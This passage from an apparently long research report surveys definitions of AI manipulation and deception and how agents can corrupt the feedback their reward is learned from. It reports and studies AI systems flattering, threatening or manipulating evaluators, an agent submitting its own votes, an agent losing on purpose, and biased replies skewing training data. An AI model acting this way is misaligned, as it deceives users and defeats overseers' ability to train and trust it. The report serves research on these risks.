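### Hidden influence

The most popular criterion is that manipulation is hidden. Daniel Susser and colleagues defended it in 2019. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses it, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

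This criterion separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues argue that if people know about an influence and accept it, it is persuasion, and if they know about it and don't accept it, it is coercion. Influence they don't know about is manipulation. But it is unclear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the origin of the message. If a hidden origin is enough, every unlabelled piece of AI-written text is manipulative, however helpful.

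Klenk argues that the test also produces false positives, because people make many decisions using mental shortcuts they don't notice. For example, someone may choose a product because they recognise its name, without realising that this was the reason. Influence that works through such a shortcut is hidden, but often nobody would object to it.

There are also false negatives, where people are manipulated even though they can see how. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers, who can know what the smell is for and still be influenced by it. In a "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel, customers can see every obstacle and still give up before they succeed.

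Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. If exposing manipulation ends it, that suggests potential victims should simply be more alert. Bengio and colleagues report that one form of exposure, labelling content as AI-generated, has not proved effective at reducing manipulation.

### Getting round a person's reasoning

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately doing this, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers facts and sound reasons that the person can examine.

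The "bypassing" half of this idea also has difficulties. Klenk points out that people accept most testimony on trust, without consciously weighing it. A user who reads "the installation worked" usually believes it. If that counts as bypassing reason, an assistant manipulates its user whenever it reports a fact. Charm and peer pressure can also be manipulative without bypassing reason. Someone who gives in to their friends may have reasoned correctly about the consequences of refusing. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which appeal to emotion and often add no information but don't seem clearly manipulative.

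The "weakening" half handles testimony better, since believing an accurate report doesn't make anyone less able to judge the next one. But applying it requires a view of what good reasoning is, and people disagree about that too.

Klenk prefers a criterion of *indifference*, under which an agent manipulates a person if it chooses a form of influence because it works, rather than because it shows the person good reasons. A recommender system that selects videos because they hold attention would be manipulative by this criterion, even if nobody intended to mislead anyone. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether terms such as "manipulation" apply when no human intention explains the influence. Klenk thinks they can, because a means of influence can have a function that nobody planned.

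Indifference describes training on approval rather well, since such training strengthens whatever raised the rating. But this includes accurate reports, which may then count as manipulative too. Klenk recognises the risk that generative AI will be manipulative by definition, and suggests comparing the system's message with the one it would have sent if it had aimed to give the user good reasons. An honest report would pass this comparison, but someone would first have to work out what that other message would have been.

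### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that definitions of manipulation draw on and explain what is difficult about each, but they don't settle on a single criterion.

The first is an *incentive* to influence people, which the causal diagrams described earlier can reveal. But a system may never discover how to act on such an incentive, and manipulation can also occur without one. For instance, a language model may copy manipulative behaviour from the novels in its training data.

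A system has *intent*, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent also covers a system that tries a harmful message once, at random, while exploring. Including intent means having to measure it, and there is no agreed way to do that.

*Covertness* has the problems already described, and it is also hard to measure by asking people whether a system influenced them, because the question encourages them to say yes.

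Manipulation may not require *harm*, since some apparent manipulation is beneficial. When a country registers everyone as an organ donor unless they object, many more people are registered, mostly because changing a default takes effort. Under one proposed definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to someone's opinions or tastes, we need to know how those would have developed otherwise and which version of the person should decide what "better off" means.

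### A causal definition of deception

Deception is a narrower idea, and easier to define. Sahbane and colleagues restate a definition by Ward, Everitt and others from *Honesty is the Best Policy*. A sender deceives a receiver about a statement if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
2. The receiver believes the statement, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe it.

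The definition relies only on behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have accepted a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can hold its ground or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating. If the opponent attacks only those who retreat, a weak defender gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for holding its ground, so it bluffs. If it were certain that no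 attack would come, it would retreat and get 3 points, so it holds its ground *in order to* prevent the attack. The opponent acts as if the defender were strong, which is false and which the defender doesn't believe, so all three conditions hold.

This definition is stricter than Lang and colleagues' "deceptive inflation", which requires no intent. It also leaves out much manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. That is deception only if you end up with a false belief, such as that your flight is unusually dangerous. If the stories merely frighten you, the definition doesn't apply.

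### Five cases

An assistant that earns reward from its user's approval might truthfully report that an installation succeeded, teach the user to read error logs, or ask, "Paper clips are handier than pencils, aren't they?" It might also openly threaten to break the user's records unless it gets the top rating, like the household robot described earlier, or praise an essay that it has assessed as poor.

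| Case | Is the influence hidden? | Does it get round or weaken reasoning? | Does it have an incentive, intent, covertness and harm? | Is it deception on the causal definition? | Does it change what the person would otherwise have wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report of success | No | No, unless trust counts as bypassing reason | No, it is neither covert nor harmful | No, the belief is true | No |
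| Teaching a skill | No | No, it strengthens reasoning | No, it is neither covert nor harmful | No | Possibly, as the user may become a stricter judge |
| Leading question | Usually | Yes | Yes, if the agent planned it and the answer harms the user | Only if it creates a false belief that the agent doesn't share | Only if the preference changes as well as the answer |
| Open threat | No | No, the user reasons correctly about bad options | No, it isn't covert | No, unless it is a bluff | No |
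| Flattery | Yes, unless the user sees through it | Usually | Yes, if the agent planned it and it harms the user | Yes, if the user believes it and the agent did it for the rating | Only if it creates a taste for praise |

The threat is the worst of the five, but a genuine threat passes every test. It is coercion rather than manipulation, so a designer who forbids only manipulation has not protected the evaluator. Teaching gets a worse mark than the threat in the last column because that test penalizes any change in what people want, including changes they would welcome. The leading question can pass the last test and still do damage, since a false answer corrupts the feedback data even if the person's preferences stay the same.

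Several entries depend on facts that aren't in the text of the conversation. Sincere and calculated praise for an essay can use identical words. Klenk makes this point with "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. A program that searches transcripts for manipulative phrases will therefore make mistakes however well it recognises them.

### Whose preferences should set the standard?

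The last column compares people with what they would have wanted without the agent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined this and other standards mathematically. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The value of a course of events is then

$$U = \sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

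where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the agent's action. The difficulty is that $\theta$ changes over time, partly because of what the agent does, so someone has to decide which $\theta$ goes into the formula.

In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100. If the system stops showing them, he changes back. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because the original Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he comes to like it, and the converted Bob wants it always to do so.

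If the system is scored by Bob's preferences at each moment, converting him loses 100 points at the first step and gains 100 at every later one. Doing nothing scores zero, so converting him is ahead from the third step, and the system does it. Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for simple cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person can get a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The gardening reader who learned to like outrage is one such case.

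It seems obvious that the original Bob should decide here, but many people would side with the later Bob if the system had got him to exercise instead. Suppose he hates the idea, comes to love it once he has started, and loses the habit if the system stops encouraging him. The numbers could be exactly the same as before, so we can't use the mathematics to tell the two cases apart, just as we couldn't use it to tell tampering from a useful factory machine in the earlier gridworld.

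Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found a flaw in each:

| Who judges | Why this seems reasonable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | It can pay to change them, as with Bob |
| The later person | Hindsight is usually better informed | The earlier person's objections don't count at all |
| The earlier person | The agent can't gain by changing the judge | It can lock in old preferences, and can still push people to change |
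| The unaffected person, as they would have developed without the agent | People change anyway, and this allows for it | The agent can't help them improve on that course, and may still push them away from it |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how their preferences develop | It rules out influence directly | In most of the examples, only inaction is allowed |
| The person at the next moment only | The agent can't plan to exploit later changes | The agent is less capable, and some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays immediately |
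| A version of the person that the designers choose | They can exclude preferences that seem corrupted | Someone has to make that choice, and the agent may still push the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become | Nobody ends up worse off by their own standard | Often only inaction satisfies everyone |

Even a system judged by a person's earlier preferences could have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues explain this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant is judged by Derek's earlier preferences, it does best by making him a poet and keeping him one, however miserable he becomes. The same is true if it is judged by the preferences Derek would have had without its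 influence, because he would have kept his ambition.

Existing systems already use some of these standards implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks use the person's preferences at each moment. Training language models on human comparisons is closest to using the person's later preferences, because evaluators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

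Using the unaffected person as the baseline is an attractive compromise, but "without the agent" can mean several things. For a social media feed, the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues lists a random selection of posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's system and no platform at all. None of these is neutral, and each might leave the same user with different political views.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply this standard to what they call delicate parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They calculate the agent's reward as if the person had developed under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. The agent may still change them as a side effect, so the method is safe only if influence not aimed at the person is unlikely to do harm, just as fumbling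 with a puzzle box is unlikely to open it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, though the weak preferences in Wu's experiment look less stable.

Another option is to ask people what influence they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The first answer is useful because people give it before the influence happens. Later approval is weaker evidence, since the converted Bob would approve too.

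### Measuring the attempt and the effect

How much manipulation an experiment finds depends largely on how the experimenters define it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation". In its experiment on reversing attitudes, six leading models succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. A model that changes someone's mind with a good argument scores as badly on this measure as one that does so by lying.

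Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the attempt and the effect separately. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. They then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

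- Some talked to a model with a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- Some talked to a model with the same kind of hidden goal but no such instructions. Its prompt told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- Some read a set of cards that favoured one side, without using AI.

Conversations lasted at least five rounds. Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The organisations and products were fictitious, and the researchers told the participants this at the end.

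The researchers measured the tendency to manipulate by having another language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model with explicit instructions and 8.8% of replies from the model with only a goal. The researchers measured success by counting the participants who strengthened or reversed their opinions, or acted on them.

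| Domain | AI compared with the cards | Explicit instructions compared with a goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models were more effective on three of four measures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both models were more effective on three of four measures | Explicit instructions strengthened more opinions, with no other significant difference |
| Health | Explicit instructions reversed more opinions, but the model with only a goal strengthened fewer | Explicit instructions reversed more opinions |

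In public policy, more than three times as many manipulative replies produced no detectable gain in effect. This is the clearest evidence that manipulating more often doesn't necessarily influence people more, because public policy is the only domain where the researchers measured both frequency and effect. In finance and health, the explicit instructions did sometimes increase the effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, while disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of tests. The model may, for example, have resorted to guilt with people who were already resisting.

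Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their measure of success by calling it "persuasive efficacy". It counts every change of mind in the intended direction, including those that good arguments produced. Both models also had hidden goals, so the experiment had no openly persuasive AI to compare them with. It therefore can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

The choice of baseline mattered here as well. The cards were unusually persuasive in the health studies, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from ordinary people. This may partly explain why the AI seemed weakest there. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country is weak evidence about another.

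Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap with a different method. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, sometimes from a version with a hidden aim, and measured how far their beliefs moved. They scored the conversations with prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, and that correlation was weak (0.14). Language models asked to predict the change directly did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46.

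Developers who filter manipulative tactics out of their training data, as Williams and colleagues tried to do, can't assume that they have removed the agent's influence on the evaluator.

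## How can an agent corrupt the data from which its reward is learned?

Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a scenario in which a city called AItopia puts a program called AIgov in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. AIgov learns what citizens want from feedback they send through a website, such as requests for better-funded schools. While experimenting with improvements to the website, AIgov discovers that it can submit unlimited feedback itself. It soon approves all of its own actions, including submitting this feedback, and the citizens' feedback has little effect on what it learns.

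AIgov can corrupt the data without misleading or threatening any citizens, by sending votes of its own. Suppose 10,000 citizens vote on a new road, with 7,000 against and 3,000 in favour. If AIgov adds 4,001 votes in favour, that side has a majority, and a reward predictor that can't tell who sent each vote will learn that the city wants the road. If more citizens object, AIgov can send more votes, so further feedback won't correct the predictor.

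Developers now often use language models instead of people to supply feedback, which creates a milder version of this problem if a model judges its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examined eight models that judged answers to medical questions. In one dataset, all eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The comparison with other judges matters because a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating bias from real differences in quality. These judges don't cast extra votes as AIgov does, but a model trained on its own rankings would probably receive too much reward for its existing habits.

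### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reasons why an agent might corrupt its feedback data. It has a direct incentive if the corrupted data will lead the predictor to give it more reward. It has an indirect incentive if an action benefits it for some other reason and corrupts the data as a side effect. For example, a cleaning robot might unplug the internet router because it needs the socket for its vacuum cleaner, which would also stop its owner's complaints from reaching it.

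We can tell the two incentives apart by comparing the agent's plan with a second plan that has the same actions and observations but clean data. If the agent would value the second plan less, it has a direct incentive to corrupt the data. The robot that only wants the socket would value both plans equally. An agent can have both incentives at once.

A direct incentive to corrupt the data can survive even if the predictor penalises corruption at first. Everitt and Hutter expect that a long enough run of false data would eventually corrupt most practical predictors. Suppose an agent loses 5 points per step for the first 20 steps of sending false data, then gains 5 points per step once the predictor is corrupted. An agent that plans 60 steps ahead finishes 100 points up. If the designers halve the speed at which the predictor learns, the penalties last for 40 steps and the same agent finishes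 100 points down. But the predictor then also takes twice as long to learn from genuine complaints. The designers could instead make the agent plan only 30 steps ahead, so that corruption would again lose points overall, but the agent would be worse at long tasks.

An indirect incentive is mainly dangerous when the corruption reinforces itself, meaning that the corrupt data lead the predictor to keep rewarding the behaviour that corrupts them. If the robot's predictor learns nothing while the router is off, the owner's complaints will arrive once the robot has finished vacuuming and plugged the router back in. But if the predictor counts silence as satisfaction, it will reward whatever the robot did during the silence, including unplugging the router. The robot will then unplug it more often, and fewer complaints will get through.

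### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, worked out what can go wrong when an agent learns its reward function and tries to maximise it at the same time. They describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it assigns to each candidate reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, the reward function it learns is on average

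$$\bar{R}_\pi = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

The process is **riggable** if this average depends on the agent's policy, and unriggable otherwise. The agent can push a riggable process towards learning a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A stricter requirement is that the process be **uninfluenceable**, which means that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$ that the agent can discover but not change:

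$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points by the banker's reward function, and being a doctor earns 1 point by the doctor's. The child asks only one parent. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would answer:

| What the child knows about the parents | Type of learning | Reason |
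|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even with either parent, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses the career by choosing the parent |

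A reader's comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* offers a way to remember the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable learning. If learning is uninfluenceable, the agent's actions never affect the correct reward function, while if it is merely unriggable, they can affect it in individual cases but not on average.

An agent's influence over the learning process can be harmful even if it has no effect on the learned reward function on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is supposed to earn reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it earns reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap and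 loses on purpose.

Riggable learning can also lead an agent to choose an action that is certain to score lower under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child one point. Under the banker's reward function, asking the father scores 10 and asking the mother scores 9. Under the doctor's, asking the father scores 1 and asking the mother scores 0. Asking the father is therefore better whichever career is right. But if the child asks the mother, it will adopt the banker's reward function and score 9, and if it asks the father, it will adopt the doctor's and score 1, so it asks the mother.

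Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. An agent with a riggable process won't necessarily make it either, but they proved that for any such process, one can reassign the reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best-scoring agent does.

Agents then learned by trial and error on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each move took 0.1 points off the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her before collecting the money. It scored 9.5, though it could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. It asked because the money didn't count in full until she had answered, even though the agent could already predict her answer.

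When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them. Without an answer, its learning process kept the odds of "banker" and "doctor" at 50:50, so it collected the money and credited itself with half of the 10 points given by the banker's reward function. Either parent would have confirmed the doctor's reward function, under which it had earned nothing. An agent can therefore corrupt its feedback data by avoiding unwelcome answers.

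Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to correct an agent as it learns. Learning methods designed to be uninfluenceable, which this report covers later, require their designers to settle much more in advance.

An agent may also want to corrupt the data from which another agent learns. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people who want different mixes of two vaccines, each with an AI assistant that learns by observing its owner. One assistant can poison the other person so that they give no feedback, which leaves the rival assistant unsure what to make. Ward also shows that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, whatever that person wants, an observer can learn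 nothing about the person's preferences from their behaviour. The same problem arises if the observer can't rule out such manipulation, even when none has happened.

### A leading question

Everitt and Hutter's paper-clip robot makes riggable learning easy to calculate. The numbers here are invented. The robot can make 10 paper clips or 4 pencils in a day, and earns one point for each item if it is the kind its supervisor wants. It learns which kind that is by asking. If it asks a neutral question, the answer is "paper clips" with probability 0.2, and its expected learned reward is

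$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5.2$$

If it asks, "Paper clips are handier than pencils, aren't they?", the answer is "paper clips" with probability 0.95, and the expected learned reward rises to

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 4 = 9.7$$

The robot gains 4.5 points from the wording alone. Suppose people answer the neutral question truthfully, and those who want paper clips say so whichever way the robot asks. Then the leading question results in three-quarters of supervisors getting paper clips when they want pencils. The intended reward falls from 5.2 to 0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.2.

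Everitt and Hutter note that a more intelligent predictor would not be misled, because it would take into account that the question had only one plausible answer. In the example, such a predictor would start with a 20% probability that the supervisor wants paper clips, and a "yes" to the leading question would raise this only to about 21% (0.2 divided by 0.95). The robot would then do best to make pencils whatever the answer, for an expected reward of 3.2. The neutral question has an expected reward of 5.2, so the robot would do better to ask that one. The learning has become uninfluenceable, because the predictor treats the answer as evidence about a fixed fact. But this requires correct figures for how strongly each wording influences people, which a real predictor would have to estimate.

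The wording of a question influences the feedback that people give. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. A clip can be judged by the points the vehicle collected or by how good its decisions were, and the better clip sometimes depends on which standard is used. Changing only the question shifted people's choices towards the intended standard, though the effect was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. The researchers wanted to make feedback more accurate, and held fixed what counted as a good outcome. No agent chose the wording in this study, but the result suggests that an agent that writes its own questions could change the data without changing what anyone wants.

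### When the model writes both options

Language models write the replies that evaluators compare, though usually not the question that evaluators answer. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that models may influence their training through what they choose to try. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studies how a model's replies can distort the feedback data even if every evaluator is honest and the model doesn't know it is in training.

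A comparison records which reply an evaluator preferred but not why, so the reward predictor may learn to reward features that didn't affect the choice. Suppose a model's good replies tend to mention "AI" and its bad replies don't. Evaluators choose the good replies for their quality, but the predictor may learn to reward the word as well. Training would then make the model use the word more often.

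Hahm and colleagues trained their starting model to have this link between quality and bias, where "bias" means any unwanted habit. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had GPT-4.1-mini write the examples. The biased examples were accurate, safe and full of the word "AI". The unbiased ones were terrible and told users to do harmful things without warning them of the consequences. The researchers tied the link to prompts containing "can you", a phrase common enough to attract no attention. After this training, the model gave biased replies to 42.4% of prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of those without it.

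They then ran the usual training process. The model wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst replies formed a pair. Only the winning reply mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, while only the losing reply did in 0.12%. Yet when two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself.

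People made similar choices. Hahm and colleagues hired 20 people online, who each picked the best and worst of four replies to 50 prompts, producing 993 usable results. In 36.05% of these, only the reply picked as best mentioned "AI", and in 1.31%, only the reply picked as worst did.

A predictor trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned a bias toward replies that mention "AI". Given two replies with similar content, it gave the higher score to the one that mentioned "AI" 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning with this predictor and a method that trains directly on the comparisons both raised the share of biased replies from 0.194 to 1.00. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the collection contain the trigger "can you", so the bias had spread far beyond the prompts that contain it. The replies also got better by GPT-4.1's judgement, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought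 that training was going well.

The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other biases. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), three promoted brands (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike), and three were instrumental goals (self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). They had the predictor choose the best of up to 16 replies instead of training the model further. All nine biases became more common. Some of the labels sound worse than the behaviour they describe. "Acquiring resources" mostly meant asking the user for more information, and "improving its own reasoning" meant asking for comments on its answers.

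"Alignment tampering" is closer to gaming than to tampering by the test used earlier, because nobody alters the evaluators' choices and the evaluators judge each pair of replies fairly. It also resembles an indirect incentive that reinforces itself. The good replies win on merit, but the resulting data are skewed, and training on them strengthens the habit that caused the skew.

### How much comes from the data?

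The bias may have grown because the predictor learned to give higher scores to replies containing the word "AI", or because the model's biased replies were better and any predictor that rewards quality would have scored them higher. Hahm and colleagues tested these possibilities separately.

The researchers first replaced their reward predictor with four from other developers, which hadn't been trained on the skewed data. When two replies were otherwise similar, all four usually scored the one without "AI" higher. But the model's unbiased replies were so poor that selecting the highest-scoring of many replies with these predictors still made the bias more common, so clean feedback data wouldn't have solved the problem.

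They then did the reverse, training two models that lacked the link with predictors that had learned from the skewed data. The share of biased replies rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. So skewed data can spread a bias to a model with no special tendency towards it, but these increases were much smaller than the rise to 100% in the main experiment. This suggests that the specially prepared starting model caused much of that rise, though the comparison is rough because the models differed in size and type.

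When the researchers added pairs in which only the winning reply was biased to an ordinary dataset, the bias began to grow once these pairs made up 5% of the total. The "can you" trigger was unnecessary. With a model whose good replies mentioned "AI" whatever the prompt, choosing the best of 16 replies raised the share of biased replies from 45.4% to 97.2%.

### Defences that failed

Hahm and colleagues tried three kinds of reward predictor that others had designed to resist misleading patterns. They measured quality by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

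| Predictor | How it is supposed to help | Biased replies after training | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Averages several predictors into one | 100% | More than 90% |
| InfoRM | Discards details of a reply that don't help explain people's choices | Up to 59% | 64% |
| RRM | Adds comparisons with replies to unrelated prompts, to balance out irrelevant features | Up to 67% | 70% |

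The two predictors that limited the bias also limited the improvement in quality. This isn't surprising, since hardly any of the model's good replies lacked the bias. If good replies nearly always contain the word "AI", the word does help explain people's choices, and a predictor has little basis for ignoring it.

Collecting fresh feedback didn't work well either. Over five rounds, the researchers gathered new comparisons from the best model so far, added them to the old ones and trained a new predictor. The bias spread quickly in the first three rounds. By the fifth it spread much more slowly, but quality also improved more slowly. The share of pairs in which both replies were biased had risen from 3.12% to 64.52%. Such pairs don't train the predictor to score the word higher or lower, because an evaluator can't reject a word by choosing between two replies that both contain it.

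The researchers partly detected the problem by generating 512 replies to each of 200 prompts and looking for prompts whose replies fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. This flagged 50 prompts for the prepared model and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you". But the method missed 44% of prompts that contained the trigger, and most of the prompts it flagged didn't contain it.

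A developer who already suspects that the predictor favors a particular feature, such as padding or jargon, can do better by adding training pairs in which the losing reply is a version of the winning one with more of that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and cut the predictors' average excess preference for such features from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This method wouldn't help with a bias that nobody had thought of.

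### Could the link arise by itself?

Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering would emerge in normal training. The answer depends partly on how strongly quality and bias are usually linked. One way to measure this link is to count how often a reply with a particular feature is preferred to a reply without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers often use to train reward predictors. The corresponding figures for Hahm and colleagues can be calculated from their counts.

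| Data | Feature | How often the reply with the feature wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hahm and colleagues, main experiment | "AI" | 99.7% |
| Hahm and colleagues, human survey | "AI" | 96.5% |
| Hahm and colleagues, deliberately weak link | "AI" | 97.2% |
| Hahm and colleagues, almost no link | "AI" | 38.4% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, ordinary data | List formatting | 65.5% |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, ordinary data | Jargon | 54.4% |

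Even the "weak" link was far stronger than either link in the ordinary data. Part of the gap arises because Hahm and colleagues compared only the best and worst of four replies, which exaggerates small differences. But with the weak link, choosing the best of 16 replies only tripled the share of biased replies, from 11.0% to 33.2%. With almost no link, the bias didn't grow at all. The links in ordinary data would therefore probably produce a much smaller effect than the headline result.

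However, a reward predictor can link a feature to winning more strongly than people's choices do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. People slightly disliked the features on average, with a correlation of −0.12 between having more of a feature and winning, while the correlation for a reward predictor was +0.36.

Such links can arise without anyone planning them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality when users selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward for this personality tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit of mentioning these creatures spread to replies outside the Nerdy personality, and some of the replies that mentioned them ended up in later training data, which reinforced the habit. This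 resembles the loop that Hahm and colleagues built, except that the reward signal itself favoured mentions of the creatures, so it is not evidence that fair comparisons between replies would have produced the same result.

A harmful bias would be harder to get past the evaluator. In the sexism experiment, GPT-4.1 was supposed to judge harmlessness, yet it nearly always ranked sexist replies above the others, but those others told users to do dangerous things. If the model had also offered helpful replies without the sexism, the evaluator would probably have chosen those. The bias most likely to spread by accident is therefore one that evaluators don't notice or don't mind, such as a slight preference for one brand.

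Someone could also create the link on purpose. A company that released an open model could train it to give its best answers when recommending the company's products. Other developers who then trained the model on honest feedback could unknowingly make it recommend those products more often.

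## How can an agent score well with a reward predictor it leaves unaltered?

Even if the evaluators are honest and well informed, the feedback data are clean, and nobody has tampered with the reward predictor, an agent can still earn reward it doesn't deserve. It can behave in ways that the predictor overrates, or feed the predictor false information through its own sensors. Developers of language models routinely run into overrated behaviour, so there is plenty of evidence about it, while false sensor inputs are still mostly theoretical.

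### A gold standard to measure against

A reward predictor can be accurate on average and still make large errors on particular replies. Training pushes the agent toward the replies with the highest predicted reward, which tend to be ones the predictor overrates, just as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value.

Measuring the damage requires the true reward, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Whichever reply this "gold" model scored higher counted as the better one. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train much smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small predictor and used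 the gold model to check whether the replies had really improved.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ replies and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. To track how far a model had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimised model's replies, of

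$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{reply})}{\pi_0(\text{reply})}$$

where $\pi$ is the optimised model's probability of giving the reply and $\pi_0$ is the starting model's. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed two simple curves:

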